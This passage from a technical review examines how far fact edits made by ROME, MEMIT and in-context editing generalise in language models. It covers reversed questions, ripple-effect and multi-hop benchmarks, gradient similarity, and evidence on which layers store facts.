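In this model, REP gained much of its robustness by damaging other facts, which is the trade-off it was meant to avoid. It also needs a person or another language model to supply a list of names for each subject. Yan and colleagues tested it only on single edits.

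### Asking from object to subject

Edits fail to generalise most clearly on reversed questions. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a model must process "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" separately from "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". The first uses the key for "Tim Cook" and the second uses the key for "Apple", so editing one barely changes the other unless the keys happen to overlap.

BAKE tests whether a model can recall an edited fact in reverse. One of its edits makes Paris the capital of England, and the reversed question is "What is the capital of England?" The edit passes if "Paris" becomes more probable than "London". Ma and colleagues kept only cases in which the unedited model preferred the old answer, so every model scores zero before editing. They also turned each reversed fact into a yes-or-no question, which an edit passes if "yes" becomes more probable than "no".

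| Model | Method | Edited prompt | Reversed question | Reversed, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 98.7 | 3.4 | 32.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 73.4 | 0.3 | 9.9 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 98.0 | 2.8 | 33.9 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 96.2 | 0.2 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | ROME | 99.7 | 0.3 | 40.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | MEMIT | 99.9 | 0.1 | 30.1 |

Ma and colleagues also measured the probability of the new answer to the reversed questions in LLaMA-2-7B, and it stayed the same or fell after editing. The model's well-known old answer, "London", which the edit never touched, might make the test seem unfair, but it can't explain this result. The result can be explained if the key for a reversed question gets almost none of the change.

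The yes-or-no scores are higher. Based on the formula, a possible reason is that "Whether the capital of England is Paris?" contains the edited subject, so the subject's key occurs and the new value enters the residual stream. But these scores are hard to interpret because every model starts at zero, so any general shift towards "yes" would count as success. Testing questions whose right answer is still "no" would show how much of the score comes from such a shift.

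A damaged model can also score well on this test. In GPT-J, an older editing method called Knowledge Neurons scored 41.1 percent on reversed questions, far above ROME's score, but it succeeded on only 39.0 percent of the edited prompts. A model with no preference between the two answers would score about 50 percent on each, so the high reversed score more likely reflects damage to the model than knowledge that works in both directions.

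Ma and colleagues tried to fix the problem with BIRD, a version of ROME that adds terms to the search for the value. These terms push the model's representation of the subject towards that of the new object combined with the reverse relation. In LLaMA-2-7B, BIRD raised the yes-or-no score from 40.8 to 42.7 percent and left the score on reversed questions at 0.3 percent. These results give little support to their description of its reverse performance as highly promising. BIRD still writes its value under the subject's key, so changing the value cannot help with a prompt in which that key never occurs.

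Putting the new fact in the prompt, called in-context editing, works much better on reversed questions. In a later version of the paper, it answered 45.8 percent of them in LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 0.3 percent for ROME and 0.8 percent for AlphaEdit. The model can therefore often use a new fact in reverse when the prompt states it, but almost never when the fact exists only as a changed value for one subject.

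Ordinary training has the same limitation. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work on the "reversal curse", in which models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" gave the right answer to the reverse question no higher probability than a random one. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* cites reversal failures in diffusion models too, even though they attend in both directions, and proposes an editing method that installs keys from both sides of the same statement. This method resembles the two separate edits that Meng and colleagues said were necessary.

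### Does an edit change tokens or concepts?

Early critics of ROME argued that it edits tokens rather than concepts. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model places it in Rome when the prompt names the tower, but answers as before when the prompt omits the name. The reversal results support this argument on a much larger scale. If the edit had changed the model's concept of Paris as a city, it should have had some effect on the model's answer when the prompt asked for the capital of England.

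The evidence fits an edit that applies to a region of key space around the original name, rather than to particular tokens. Other names for the subject often fall inside this region, as do some other subjects. Shuffling a name keeps all its tokens, but ROME then worked only 13.7 percent of the time in LLaMA-2-7B. It worked far more often with alternative names, many of which must have contained different tokens. An edit can also spill over to a subject whose name shares no tokens with the original, if the two keys are close.

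A fair test of the criticism would also check how the model handles facts that nobody has edited. If training stores the link from "Tim Cook" to "Apple" separately from the link from "Apple" to "Tim Cook", an edit that changes only one of them is no more superficial than the fact it replaced. The same could be true of different names for one subject. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces RedirectQA, a dataset built from Wikipedia's redirect pages, in which questions about the same fact use different names for its subject, such as "NYT" and "The New York Times". It tests ordinary recall, but running it before and after an edit would distinguish names that the edit missed from names under which the model couldn't recall the fact in the first place.

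## Tests of whether the consequences of an edit follow

Suppose an edit adds the fact that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp. If the model already has Lily-Rose Depp as Johnny Depp's daughter, it should then also name her as Jack's sibling. This follows from what "son" and "sibling" mean, so a model that gives Jack the new father but not the new sister is inconsistent. Cohen and colleagues use this example to argue that testing one fact at a time isn't enough.

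Neither ROME nor MEMIT works out such consequences. The 2026 paper *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, which covers newer methods that try to do so, states that ROME does not explicitly propagate updates to neighbouring facts. In this example, the search for the new value rewards only "Johnny Depp".

### Six tests for each edit

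Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 5,000 edits according to the paper's abstract, but the three subsets in the paper add up to 4,000. The first subset has 2,000 facts that had recently changed in Wikidata, a public database of fact triples. The other two have 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. The recent edits insert true facts, while the others swap in a false object of the same type, such as London as the capital of France. Hand-written rules and templates for 54 relations turn each edit into about 19 to 27 test questions.

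The paper illustrates its six criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Compositionality I (facts about the new object) | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II (reaching the subject through something else) | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
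| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

The model writes up to 20 tokens, and an answer passes if they include the right object or another name for it. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on their own prompt, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit. For GPT-J, this left about a third of the questions in the recent and random subsets and 76 percent in the popular one. Because of this filter, a low score can't be explained by a failed edit or by a model that never had the related facts.

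These are the percentages for popular subjects. For in-context editing, the sentence added to the prompt began with "Imagine that".

| Criterion | ROME, GPT-J | MEMIT, GPT-J | ROME, LLaMA-7B | In-context, LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 5.5 | 7.0 | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | 44.1 | 45.9 | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | 21.0 | 23.7 | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 98.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
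| Preservation | 99.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 22.3 | 24.8 | 20.6 | 78.0 |

ROME and MEMIT average about 50 percent over the six criteria, but both score nearly 100 percent on aliases and preservation and much lower on every criterion that requires combining the new fact with another one. They also score very low on relation specificity, and CounterFact's specificity test doesn't measure this kind of damage.

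The alias scores seem too high compared with Yan and colleagues' results, in which ROME failed on more than a third of renamed subjects in LLaMA-2-7B. Part of the difference is probably due to the RippleEdits filter, which keeps an alias only if the model gave the old answer under that name before the edit. This removes names that the model never connected with the subject. RippleEdits also uses more lenient scoring, which accepts the answer anywhere in 20 tokens.

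Logical generalisation varies widely between subsets. ROME in GPT-J scored 53.8 percent on random facts, 15.2 on recent ones and 5.5 on popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that edits to popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on them. That may be true, but having more consequences doesn't by itself make any one of them harder to get right. Alternatively, training texts may state the old consequences of popular facts so often that the model can recall them without deriving them.

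Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, found a related pattern in newer Qwen and Gemma models updated by fine-tuning. Facts that a model originally got right were more likely to become wrong after an update to a connected fact if their answers were frequently referenced entities. Name similarity hardly predicted which facts would become wrong (a correlation of 0.05). However, this is evidence about damage, and a fact that is easy to damage may not be easy to update correctly.

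The two are easy to confuse because some researchers use "ripple effect" for the damage. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a side effect that editing methods should eliminate. The paper reports that edits mostly disturb facts whose embeddings (the model's internal vectors for them) are similar to the edited fact's. A method that reduces ripple effects in this sense may not help the edited model name Jack Depp's sister correctly.

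### In-context editing does better

Averaged over the three subsets, in-context editing beat ROME by 29 points in LLaMA-7B and by more than 10 in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. So these models can often answer correctly about the consequences of a new fact when the fact is in the prompt. The comparison is imperfect because Cohen and colleagues judged each method on the edits it had made successfully, and these weren't always the same edits. On recent facts in GPT-NeoX, ROME did slightly better, averaging 71.4 percent against 69.9 for in-context editing.

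Putting the new fact in the prompt does not fully solve logical generalisation either. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored only 31.0 percent on popular subjects, well below the much smaller LLaMA. Cohen and colleagues read 100 responses from each model and found that GPT-3 declined to answer in 49 percent of them and LLaMA in 28 percent. "Unknown" is a cautious reply to a question with a false premise, but it counts as a failure here.

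### Later tests of MEMIT

Several groups have since run MEMIT on the popular subset with newer models. *SUIT* includes a test of 100 single edits, in an appendix that doesn't name the model. Park and Jo followed the same protocol in 2026. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) used a larger set of edits and merged the two compositionality scores into one.

| Study | Model | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Aliases | Preservation | Relation specificity |
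|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SUIT* | not named | 18.8 | 25.6 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 7.4 | 22.0 |
| Park and Jo | LLaMA-3 | 19 | 45 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 65 |
| Park and Jo | Qwen2.5 | 6 | 39 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 41 |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 18.6 | 34.3 (merged) | 34.3 (merged) | 75.7 | 31.2 | 38.0 |

The alias scores range from 13 to 100 percent, too widely to conclude much about MEMIT. The score of 13.1 is the outlier. In the same test, AlphaEdit, which is built on MEMIT, scored 100 on both aliases and preservation, and its other scores were close to those Park and Jo report for MEMIT in LLaMA-3. A preservation score of 7.4 means the model lost nearly all the other correct objects, such as a person's remaining siblings. One edit shouldn't normally do that, so a badly tuned or damaged MEMIT run seems more likely than a real weakness with aliases.

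Only 44 percent of Park and Jo's LLaMA-3 edits passed the initial check that the edit had worked, and their other scores cover only those edits.

Logical generalisation, by contrast, is low in every row. Dong and colleagues tested whether missing knowledge explained the low scores. For example, the expected answer to a question about a graduate's location may depend on a university being in one city when the model gives another. When they removed the questions whose linking facts the model couldn't supply, MEMIT's score in Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose only from 18.6 to 19.3 percent.

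They also tried writing the linking facts into the prompt, this time with MEMIT-Merge, the variant that better handles several edits to one subject. The merged compositionality score rose from 33.2 to 68.4 percent, while logical generalisation rose only from 19.3 to 33.1. The compositionality gain may partly come from copying. If the prompt states Carminowe's profession before a question about the profession of Prince's sibling, it already contains the answer. The linking facts will often contain the answer in the logical generalisation tests too, which makes the smaller gain there more striking.

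Dong and colleagues' solution, ChainEdit, works out the consequences before editing. It finds rules in Wikidata, such as that a person's mother is the spouse of their father. After an edit to Alice's father, it queries the model for the new father's spouse and edits Alice's mother to match. With this addition, MEMIT's logical generalisation rose from 18.6 to 58.7 percent. Its success on the original edits fell from 99.8 to 90.0 percent, which is expected when several edits share a subject and therefore a key, and MEMIT-Merge brought it back to 98.2 percent. The weights can evidently hold many of the consequences if these are derived separately before they are edited in.

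### MQuAKE: questions that need several facts

RippleEdits stays within two steps of the edited fact. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next. It includes only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact. For each chain, ChatGPT wrote three versions of a question that names the first subject and asks for the last object.

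In one chain of facts, Andrew Stanton created the film *WALL-E*, he works for Pixar, and Pixar has its headquarters in Emeryville. One edit changes the film's creator to James Watt, and another changes the location of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. After both edits, the model should answer "Beijing" when asked "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?"

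The dataset of false facts has 9,218 such chains, of which Zhong and colleagues used 3,000. A second dataset has 1,868 chains with real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as Rishi Sunak becoming prime minister. A model passes if it gets any of the three versions right. The scores below are for editing one chain at a time, and unedited models are scored against the old answers.

| Model and edits | Method | Edited facts recalled | All facts in the chain recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop, in steps |
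|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, false facts | Unedited | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| | ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| | MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| Vicuna-7B, false facts | Unedited | – | 62.4 | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| | ROME | 99.7 | 92.1 | 6.9 | 12.1 |
| | MEMIT | 95.8 | 84.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| GPT-J, real changes | Unedited | – | 100.0 | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 97.7 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
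| | MEMIT | 100.0 | 98.9 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

Before editing, GPT-J correctly answered only 40.5 percent of the questions about false-fact chains, even though it could recall every fact in every chain. Editing therefore doesn't account for all of ROME's 93 percent failure rate.

ROME left all the facts of a chain in place 84.6 percent of the time. If the edited model combined them as well as the unedited model, which answered 40.5 percent of the questions, it would answer about 34 percent (0.846 × 40.5). That is a fairer target, but the edited model answered only 7.4 percent. Weak reasoning in the original model therefore explains a large part of the failure, but not the gap between 34 and 7.4 percent.

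Even this target may be somewhat too high. Some of the unedited model's right answers probably did not require chaining facts together, because a training text about *WALL-E* can mention Emeryville directly. No text connects the film with Beijing, so the edited model has to use the whole chain. The drop after editing therefore reflects both the loss of these shortcuts and difficulty in using the edited facts.

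Final answers can also be right by accident. For methods that split a question into parts, *PokeMQA* (2023) adds a stricter score that requires every intermediate answer to match the correct chain.

### What changes when the model reasons in steps

For the last column of the table, Zhong and colleagues prompted the models with examples that included written-out reasoning. This made almost no difference to unedited GPT-J on the false-fact chains, but it raised ROME's score from 7.4 to 19.9 percent. By the same calculation as before, the target is now about 33 percent, so ROME reaches roughly 60 percent of it. MEMIT improved less, to about a third of its target.

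Writing out the steps may help because it can produce the key that an edit needs. The question about *WALL-E* doesn't contain the words "University of Glasgow", so the key for the university's new location doesn't occur in it. Once the model has written the university's name as an intermediate answer, the key occurs and the edit can act. The order of the layers may also matter, and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores edits to the first and second fact of a chain separately.

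By this reasoning, Compositionality II should also be very hard, because a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records does not contain Prince's name. The scores of zero in the later MEMIT tests fit this prediction. The 2023 scores of 16 to 24 percent on popular subjects fit it less well, unless the models sometimes named the missing person within their 20 tokens.

Zhong and colleagues then left GPT-J's weights alone and stored the new facts as a list of sentences. Their method, MeLLo, has the model split the question into parts, answer each one, look up the most relevant sentence in the list, and correct the answer if the two conflict. With MeLLo, GPT-J correctly answered 38.9 percent of the questions about false facts and 85.9 percent of those about real changes, compared with 11.8 and 4.8 percent for MEMIT with step-by-step reasoning. Splitting the question clearly helps in itself,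 because 85.9 percent is far above what unedited GPT-J managed with the old facts. MeLLo's score fell as the list grew, reaching 14.2 percent when the list held the edits for all 3,000 chains, though this was still above MEMIT's 5.4 percent.

### When it is unclear what should follow

All these tests require knowing what the consequences of an edit are, and Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody knows. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. An edit that changes the Space Needle's location to London comes with no source, evidence or conversation to help interpret it.

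An edit that places the tower in Paris also leaves the tower's history open. It may have been shipped there from Seattle, or it may never have stood in Seattle. Its country should be France in both cases, but the reason it was built would differ.

Family relations can be ambiguous in the same way. Dong and colleagues point out that if an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings, either Alice's father or Carol's could become the father of both. Both updates are consistent, but a benchmark that accepts only one will mark the other wrong.

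The objection is a good reason not to treat these scores as precise, and perhaps to discard some questions, but it can't explain most of the failures. Changes that really happened have definite consequences, and models edited with ROME and MEMIT each correctly answered 0.3 percent of MQuAKE's questions about them without reasoning in steps. Some invented edits also have clear consequences. For example, if an edit makes one person the sibling of another, the second must also be a sibling of the first.

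In-context editing answers many more of the same ambiguous questions correctly. Part of its lead may come from the wording of the prompt, because "Imagine that" gives the model a hint about how to read the new fact, and a weight edit gives no such hint.

Hase and colleagues propose a cleaner test, in which they train a model on an artificial world where a Bayesian calculation gives the correct probability of every related fact.

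### Gradient similarity as a predictor of propagation

If some consequences follow and others don't, it would be useful to know in advance which ones will. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a measure based on gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability lists, for every weight in the model, how much a small increase in that weight would raise the probability. They compute it for the original fact x and for a related fact y, and take the cosine of the angle between the two:

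GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(aᵧ | qᵧ))

Here q is a question and a is its answer before the edit. A cosine of 1 means the two answers depend on the weights in the same proportions, and 0 means a small gradient step that makes one answer more likely does not make the other more likely. Qin and colleagues treat the gradient as showing where the model stores a fact, so they expected facts with similar gradients to change together.

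The measure is closely related to key overlap. For one weight matrix and one token position, the gradient is a column g times a row kᵀ, where k is the key and g is the direction in which a change to the matrix's output most raises the answer's probability. The cosine between two such gradients is then a simple product:

cos(g₁, g₂) × cos(k₁, k₂)

If two facts' keys have a cosine of 0.5 and their output directions have a cosine of 0.8, their gradients have a cosine of 0.4, the product of the two. The gradients are therefore similar only if the facts have similar keys and also respond to similar changes in the value. A real gradient sums over many positions and covers many matrices, so the product is only approximate, but it shows why a question that never triggers the edited key would tend to have low gradient similarity.

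Qin and colleagues made ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B and tested them with RippleEdits questions, mostly about popular subjects. They measured success in three ways: how often the right answer appeared in 50 sampled continuations, how much its log-probability rose, and that rise divided by the rise for the edited fact. The correlation between success and gradient similarity was as high as 0.85, but it disappeared for preservation and relation specificity questions, whose answers the edit should not change.

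The correlation is strong, but their plots show two clusters of points, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two clusters can produce a high overall correlation even if similarity predicts little within either one. It would help to know the correlation among successful edits alone.

### Counter-intuitive failures

The more revealing cases are those where logic and similarity lead to different predictions. One edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. The edited models then also complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", much as later models did in Liu and colleagues' tests of negated prompts. The probabilities of the new answer after the plain and negated sentences rise almost together.

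The paper's abstract and conclusion associate such failures with very low gradient similarity, but its results for negation show the opposite. The original and negated sentences have very similar gradients, and the edit fails because it spreads from one to the other when it shouldn't. High similarity seems to predict that the new answer will carry over, whether or not it should.

A second kind of failure is similar. Asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the edited model may answer "Syria". The gradient for "Syria" as an answer to this question is more similar to that of the edited fact than the gradient for "Arabic" is. (Arabic isn't a certain consequence of Syrian citizenship, but "Syria" is wrong in any case.)

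Edits fail to transfer between languages for the reason the theory predicts. Qin and colleagues edited facts in Baichuan, a bilingual model, in Chinese or English and asked about them in the other language. The model performed poorly, and most similarities were close to zero.

They acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity causes propagation, and they offer no way of using it to improve an edit. Their argument also has a gap, because their main measure uses the gradients of the old answers, "United States" and "English". An edit could make both answers less likely without replacing "English" with "Arabic".

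### Several causes can produce the same wrong answer

Suppose the Space Needle edit succeeds, but the model still answers "the United States" when asked for the tower's country. Layers that the edit didn't touch may still contribute the old location. The new value may make the word "Paris" likely without carrying the information that the tower is in France. Or the model may have learned the tower's country separately from its city, in which case even a perfect edit to the city would leave the country unchanged. All three explanations predict the same answer, so the answer alone can't show which is correct. The theoretical work on identifiability makes this point more generally.

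Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 wrong answers that LLaMA-7B gave after ROME edits. Only 20.5 percent were the old answer. In 45 percent of cases the model avoided answering, with words such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and in the remaining 34.5 percent it gave a wrong object or unrelated text. Leftover traces of the old fact can't easily explain these last two kinds of error.

But the sample seems to have included all six criteria. On relation specificity the old answer is correct, so it can't appear among the failures. The old answer's share of failed consequences must then be higher than 20.5 percent.

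The success of in-context editing also doesn't establish why the consequences of a weight edit often fail to follow. It shows that the model can often reason from a fact stated in the prompt, but such a fact differs from a weight edit because it has its own tokens, which every later position can attend to and every layer processes. The question format may also matter, since most of these tests use short completions rather than chat answers. To find out which difference is responsible, researchers have to change the model's internal states one at a time while it answers.

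## Interventions on layers: where facts are stored and where edits work

A popular explanation for these failures is that a language model spreads each fact over many layers, so rewriting one layer, or even six, leaves too much of the old fact in place. This explanation combines three claims: many layers contribute to recalling a fact, an edit to one layer leaves the old fact in the others, and editing more layers would make the new fact generalise. Each needs its own evidence, because an edit to one layer could still work well in a model that uses many layers for recall.

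### How many layers does recall need?

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for small sets of layers that are enough to produce a correct answer. They ran the model on the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and on the same prompt about Bill Gates. At the position of the name, they let a few chosen layers process Merkel's vectors and gave vectors from the Gates run to the layers in between. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the layers in between.

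They tested 2,000 CounterFact prompts in each of two models. On average, LLaMA 3.1 8B needed about five of its 32 layers per fact, and Qwen3 8B needed about seven of its 36. Very few facts needed only one layer. The necessary layers were not all consecutive for 33 percent of the facts in LLaMA and 79 percent in Qwen.

Processing at the name's position usually finished early, by about layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen. But when the researchers extended their search to deeper layers, they found a different set that also produced the answer for 80 percent of the facts in LLaMA and 83 percent in Qwen. These backup sets ended around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen.

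Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store each fact across the weights of several layers, but their experiment shows only that recall needs several layers. Some of those layers may just combine "Angela" and "Merkel" into a representation of one person, which the model would need for any question about Merkel. The backup sets are also hard to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model may never use them when nobody interferes with its states.

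### Tracing effects and edit success

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this one fact at a time. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one, restoring five consecutive MLP layers at a time. They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and scored the result like this:

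rewrite score = (P(new object) after − P(new object) before) / (1 − P(new object) before)

A score of 1 means that the edit made the new object certain, and 0 means that it changed nothing.

For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that MEMIT edits in GPT-J, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. (Hase and colleagues count layers from 1, so MEMIT's layers 3 to 8 are their 4 to 9.) The peak positions are approximate, because they move towards the two ends of the network when researchers restore fewer layers at a time.

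At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

The researchers also used regression to predict the rewrite score across all the layers. The edit layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the score (R² = 0.947), and the tracing effect alone accounted for 1.6% (R² = 0.016). Both together accounted for 94.8% (R² = 0.948), so tracing results add almost nothing to the prediction once the edit layer is known.

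The regression's 0.947 is less impressive than it looks, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation must therefore come from the difference between the last layer and the rest, so the regression mainly shows that the last layer is a poor place to edit. Scores this close to the maximum also leave little variation for the tracing effect to predict.

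Paraphrase scores are a better test because they vary more. The edit layer alone gave an R² of 0.279 for these scores, and adding the tracing effect raised it to 0.303. Tracing therefore helps predict paraphrase generalisation, but very little. About 70 percent of the variation remains unexplained, so most of the difference in how well edits generalise comes from something other than the choice of layer or the size of the tracing effect.

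Another possibility is that GPT-J stores most facts across so many layers that any edit reaches part of the fact. To check this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The R² was 0.927 with the layer alone and 0.929 with tracing added, so tracing added almost nothing even where it seemed to give a clear location.

### Four other editing tasks

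Inserting a new fact may be the wrong way to test where a fact is stored, so Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks, some of them much closer to causal tracing. The table shows each task for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", with R² values for ROME and for fine-tuning five adjacent layers.

| Task | Aim of the edit | ROME, layer only | ROME, with tracing | Fine-tuning, layer only | Fine-tuning, with tracing |
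|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edit | Answer "Sweden" | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the model gives when noise garbles the name | 0.294 | 0.310 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.698 | 0.700 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.424 | 0.436 |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even when noise garbles the name | 0.422 | 0.425 | 0.634 | 0.666 |

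Fact forcing, which shares its noisy input and goal with causal tracing, produced the largest gain, 3.2 percentage points with fine-tuning. The erasure results count more strongly against the idea that a fact is stored in a particular layer. If it were, that layer should be the best place to remove it, yet tracing added at most 0.3 points for any of the four editing methods tested. Applying MEMIT over five layers did not strengthen the relationship between tracing results and edit success either.

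All of this evidence comes from short English prompts and two very old models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* gives related evidence from LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. The researchers used a corrected ROME to edit every fact at every layer, then compared each fact's best layer with the single best layer for the whole dataset. On CounterFact, one fixed layer reached an efficacy of at least 98.7 percent in all three models tested, against 100 percent for individually chosen layers. The gap was larger on a set of biographies, where a fixed layer in Gemma3-12B scored 85.4 percent and individually chosen layers scored 93.0 percent. The layer selected by causal tracing scored only 68.2 percent on the same test. Evidently, edits don't need a separate layer for each fact.

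### How one layer can override the others

Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME works at layers where tracing finds little because an edit at one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling because later layers need the right input from earlier ones, and they cite evidence that arbitrary swaps between layers badly damage a model. Meng and colleagues had relied on evidence that swaps do surprisingly little. Both findings could be right if swapping layers is fairly harmless only when the layers are neighbours.

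The running sum in the residual stream helps explain overriding. Suppose the layers together add 10 points to the score for "Seattle". ROME runs the whole model when it searches for a value, so only the total affects the search. It might find a change that takes 10 points from "Seattle" and gives 10 to "Paris". This change has the same effect whether ten layers each added one point or one layer added all ten. If a reworded prompt produces only 40 percent of the change, "Seattle" has 6 points and "Paris" has 4 in both cases.

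In this simplified picture, an edit has the same effect however widely the model spreads the fact across layers, even on paraphrases. The picture is incomplete because real layers also respond to the output of earlier layers. But it shows why successful edits at many layers are poor evidence of where a fact is stored. The model may store the fact in all of those layers, or it may store it in one and respond to a strong enough signal from any other.

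Distributed storage could make an edit fail only if the old fact still reaches the answer through layers or token positions that the edit doesn't affect, as may happen in multi-hop questions.

Causal tracing may still help with choosing which token position to edit, even though it fails at choosing the layer. Hase and colleagues point out that it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They note that a fact-by-fact regression, like the one they ran for layers, would be stronger evidence than this average.

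### Does the old fact survive an edit?

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found a way to restore old answers using a single mask, which sets some of the weights in an edited matrix to zero. They trained the mask on 3,000 CounterFact edits, then applied it to other edits involving the same ten relations. The table shows how often the old object again became more probable than the new one.

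| Model | ROME edits reversed | MEMIT edits reversed | Weights removed (ROME, MEMIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 82 | 74 | 10.0, 4.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 79 | 78 | 10.0, 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68 | 70 | 15.3, 7.9 |

All figures are percentages, and those for removed weights refer to one edited matrix. In most cases the model's top prediction also returned to what it was before the edit.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without erasing them, and that this explains why edits don't propagate to the consequences of the edited facts. Their results suggest that the old information survives, but not that it survives in other layers. ROME adds its change to the old matrix, so subtracting that change would restore every old answer, even if this matrix had held the entire fact. A mask that undoes much of the change could restore old answers for the same reason.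 They didn't test the consequences of the edited facts, so their explanation of why edits don't propagate remains a conjecture.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, a January 2026 study of GPT-J, provides weaker evidence. After a ROME edit, the old answer was still among the model's ten most probable predictions in 46 percent of cases. But a prompt that asks for a city makes many cities fairly probable. Comparing the old answer with other plausible wrong answers would show whether the model still favours it over them.

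### Two-hop questions use early layers, then later ones

The best evidence for distributed storage comes from questions that chain two facts. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied how six LLaMA and Pythia models complete prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from "Imagine" to John Lennon, whom the prompt doesn't name, and from him to Yoko Ono.

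To find out when each name appears, they copied a vector from one layer into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what the vector encodes. "John Lennon" tended to appear in early layers, at the token "Imagine", and "Yoko Ono" in later layers, at the last token of the prompt. In LLaMA 3 8B, the average layers for the first and second names were 8.9 and 13.5 when the model answered correctly, and 11.9 and 17.2 when it answered incorrectly. The method found the intermediate name at the first position in only 41 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model, so other routes to the answer probably exist.

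If the model finds the intermediate name too late, the remaining layers may not contain the second fact. Biran and colleagues tested this on questions that models had got wrong despite answering both single facts correctly. They took a vector from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and let the model continue, which gave it a second pass through the early layers. For 32 to 66 percent of these questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. That is an upper limit on the benefit, and some of the successes may be due to luck, because a 32-layer model offers almost 500 pairs of layers and only one has to work.

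*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to editing. Suppose an edit changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford, and someone asks for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. In GPT-J, information about the unnamed intermediate subject (here Spain) peaked around layers 15 to 17 at the last token of such questions, and information about the answer peaked around layers 21 to 24. Weakening the signal for the intermediate subject in the middle layers made the answer less probable. An edit in layers 3 to 8 comes too early to affect this lookup.

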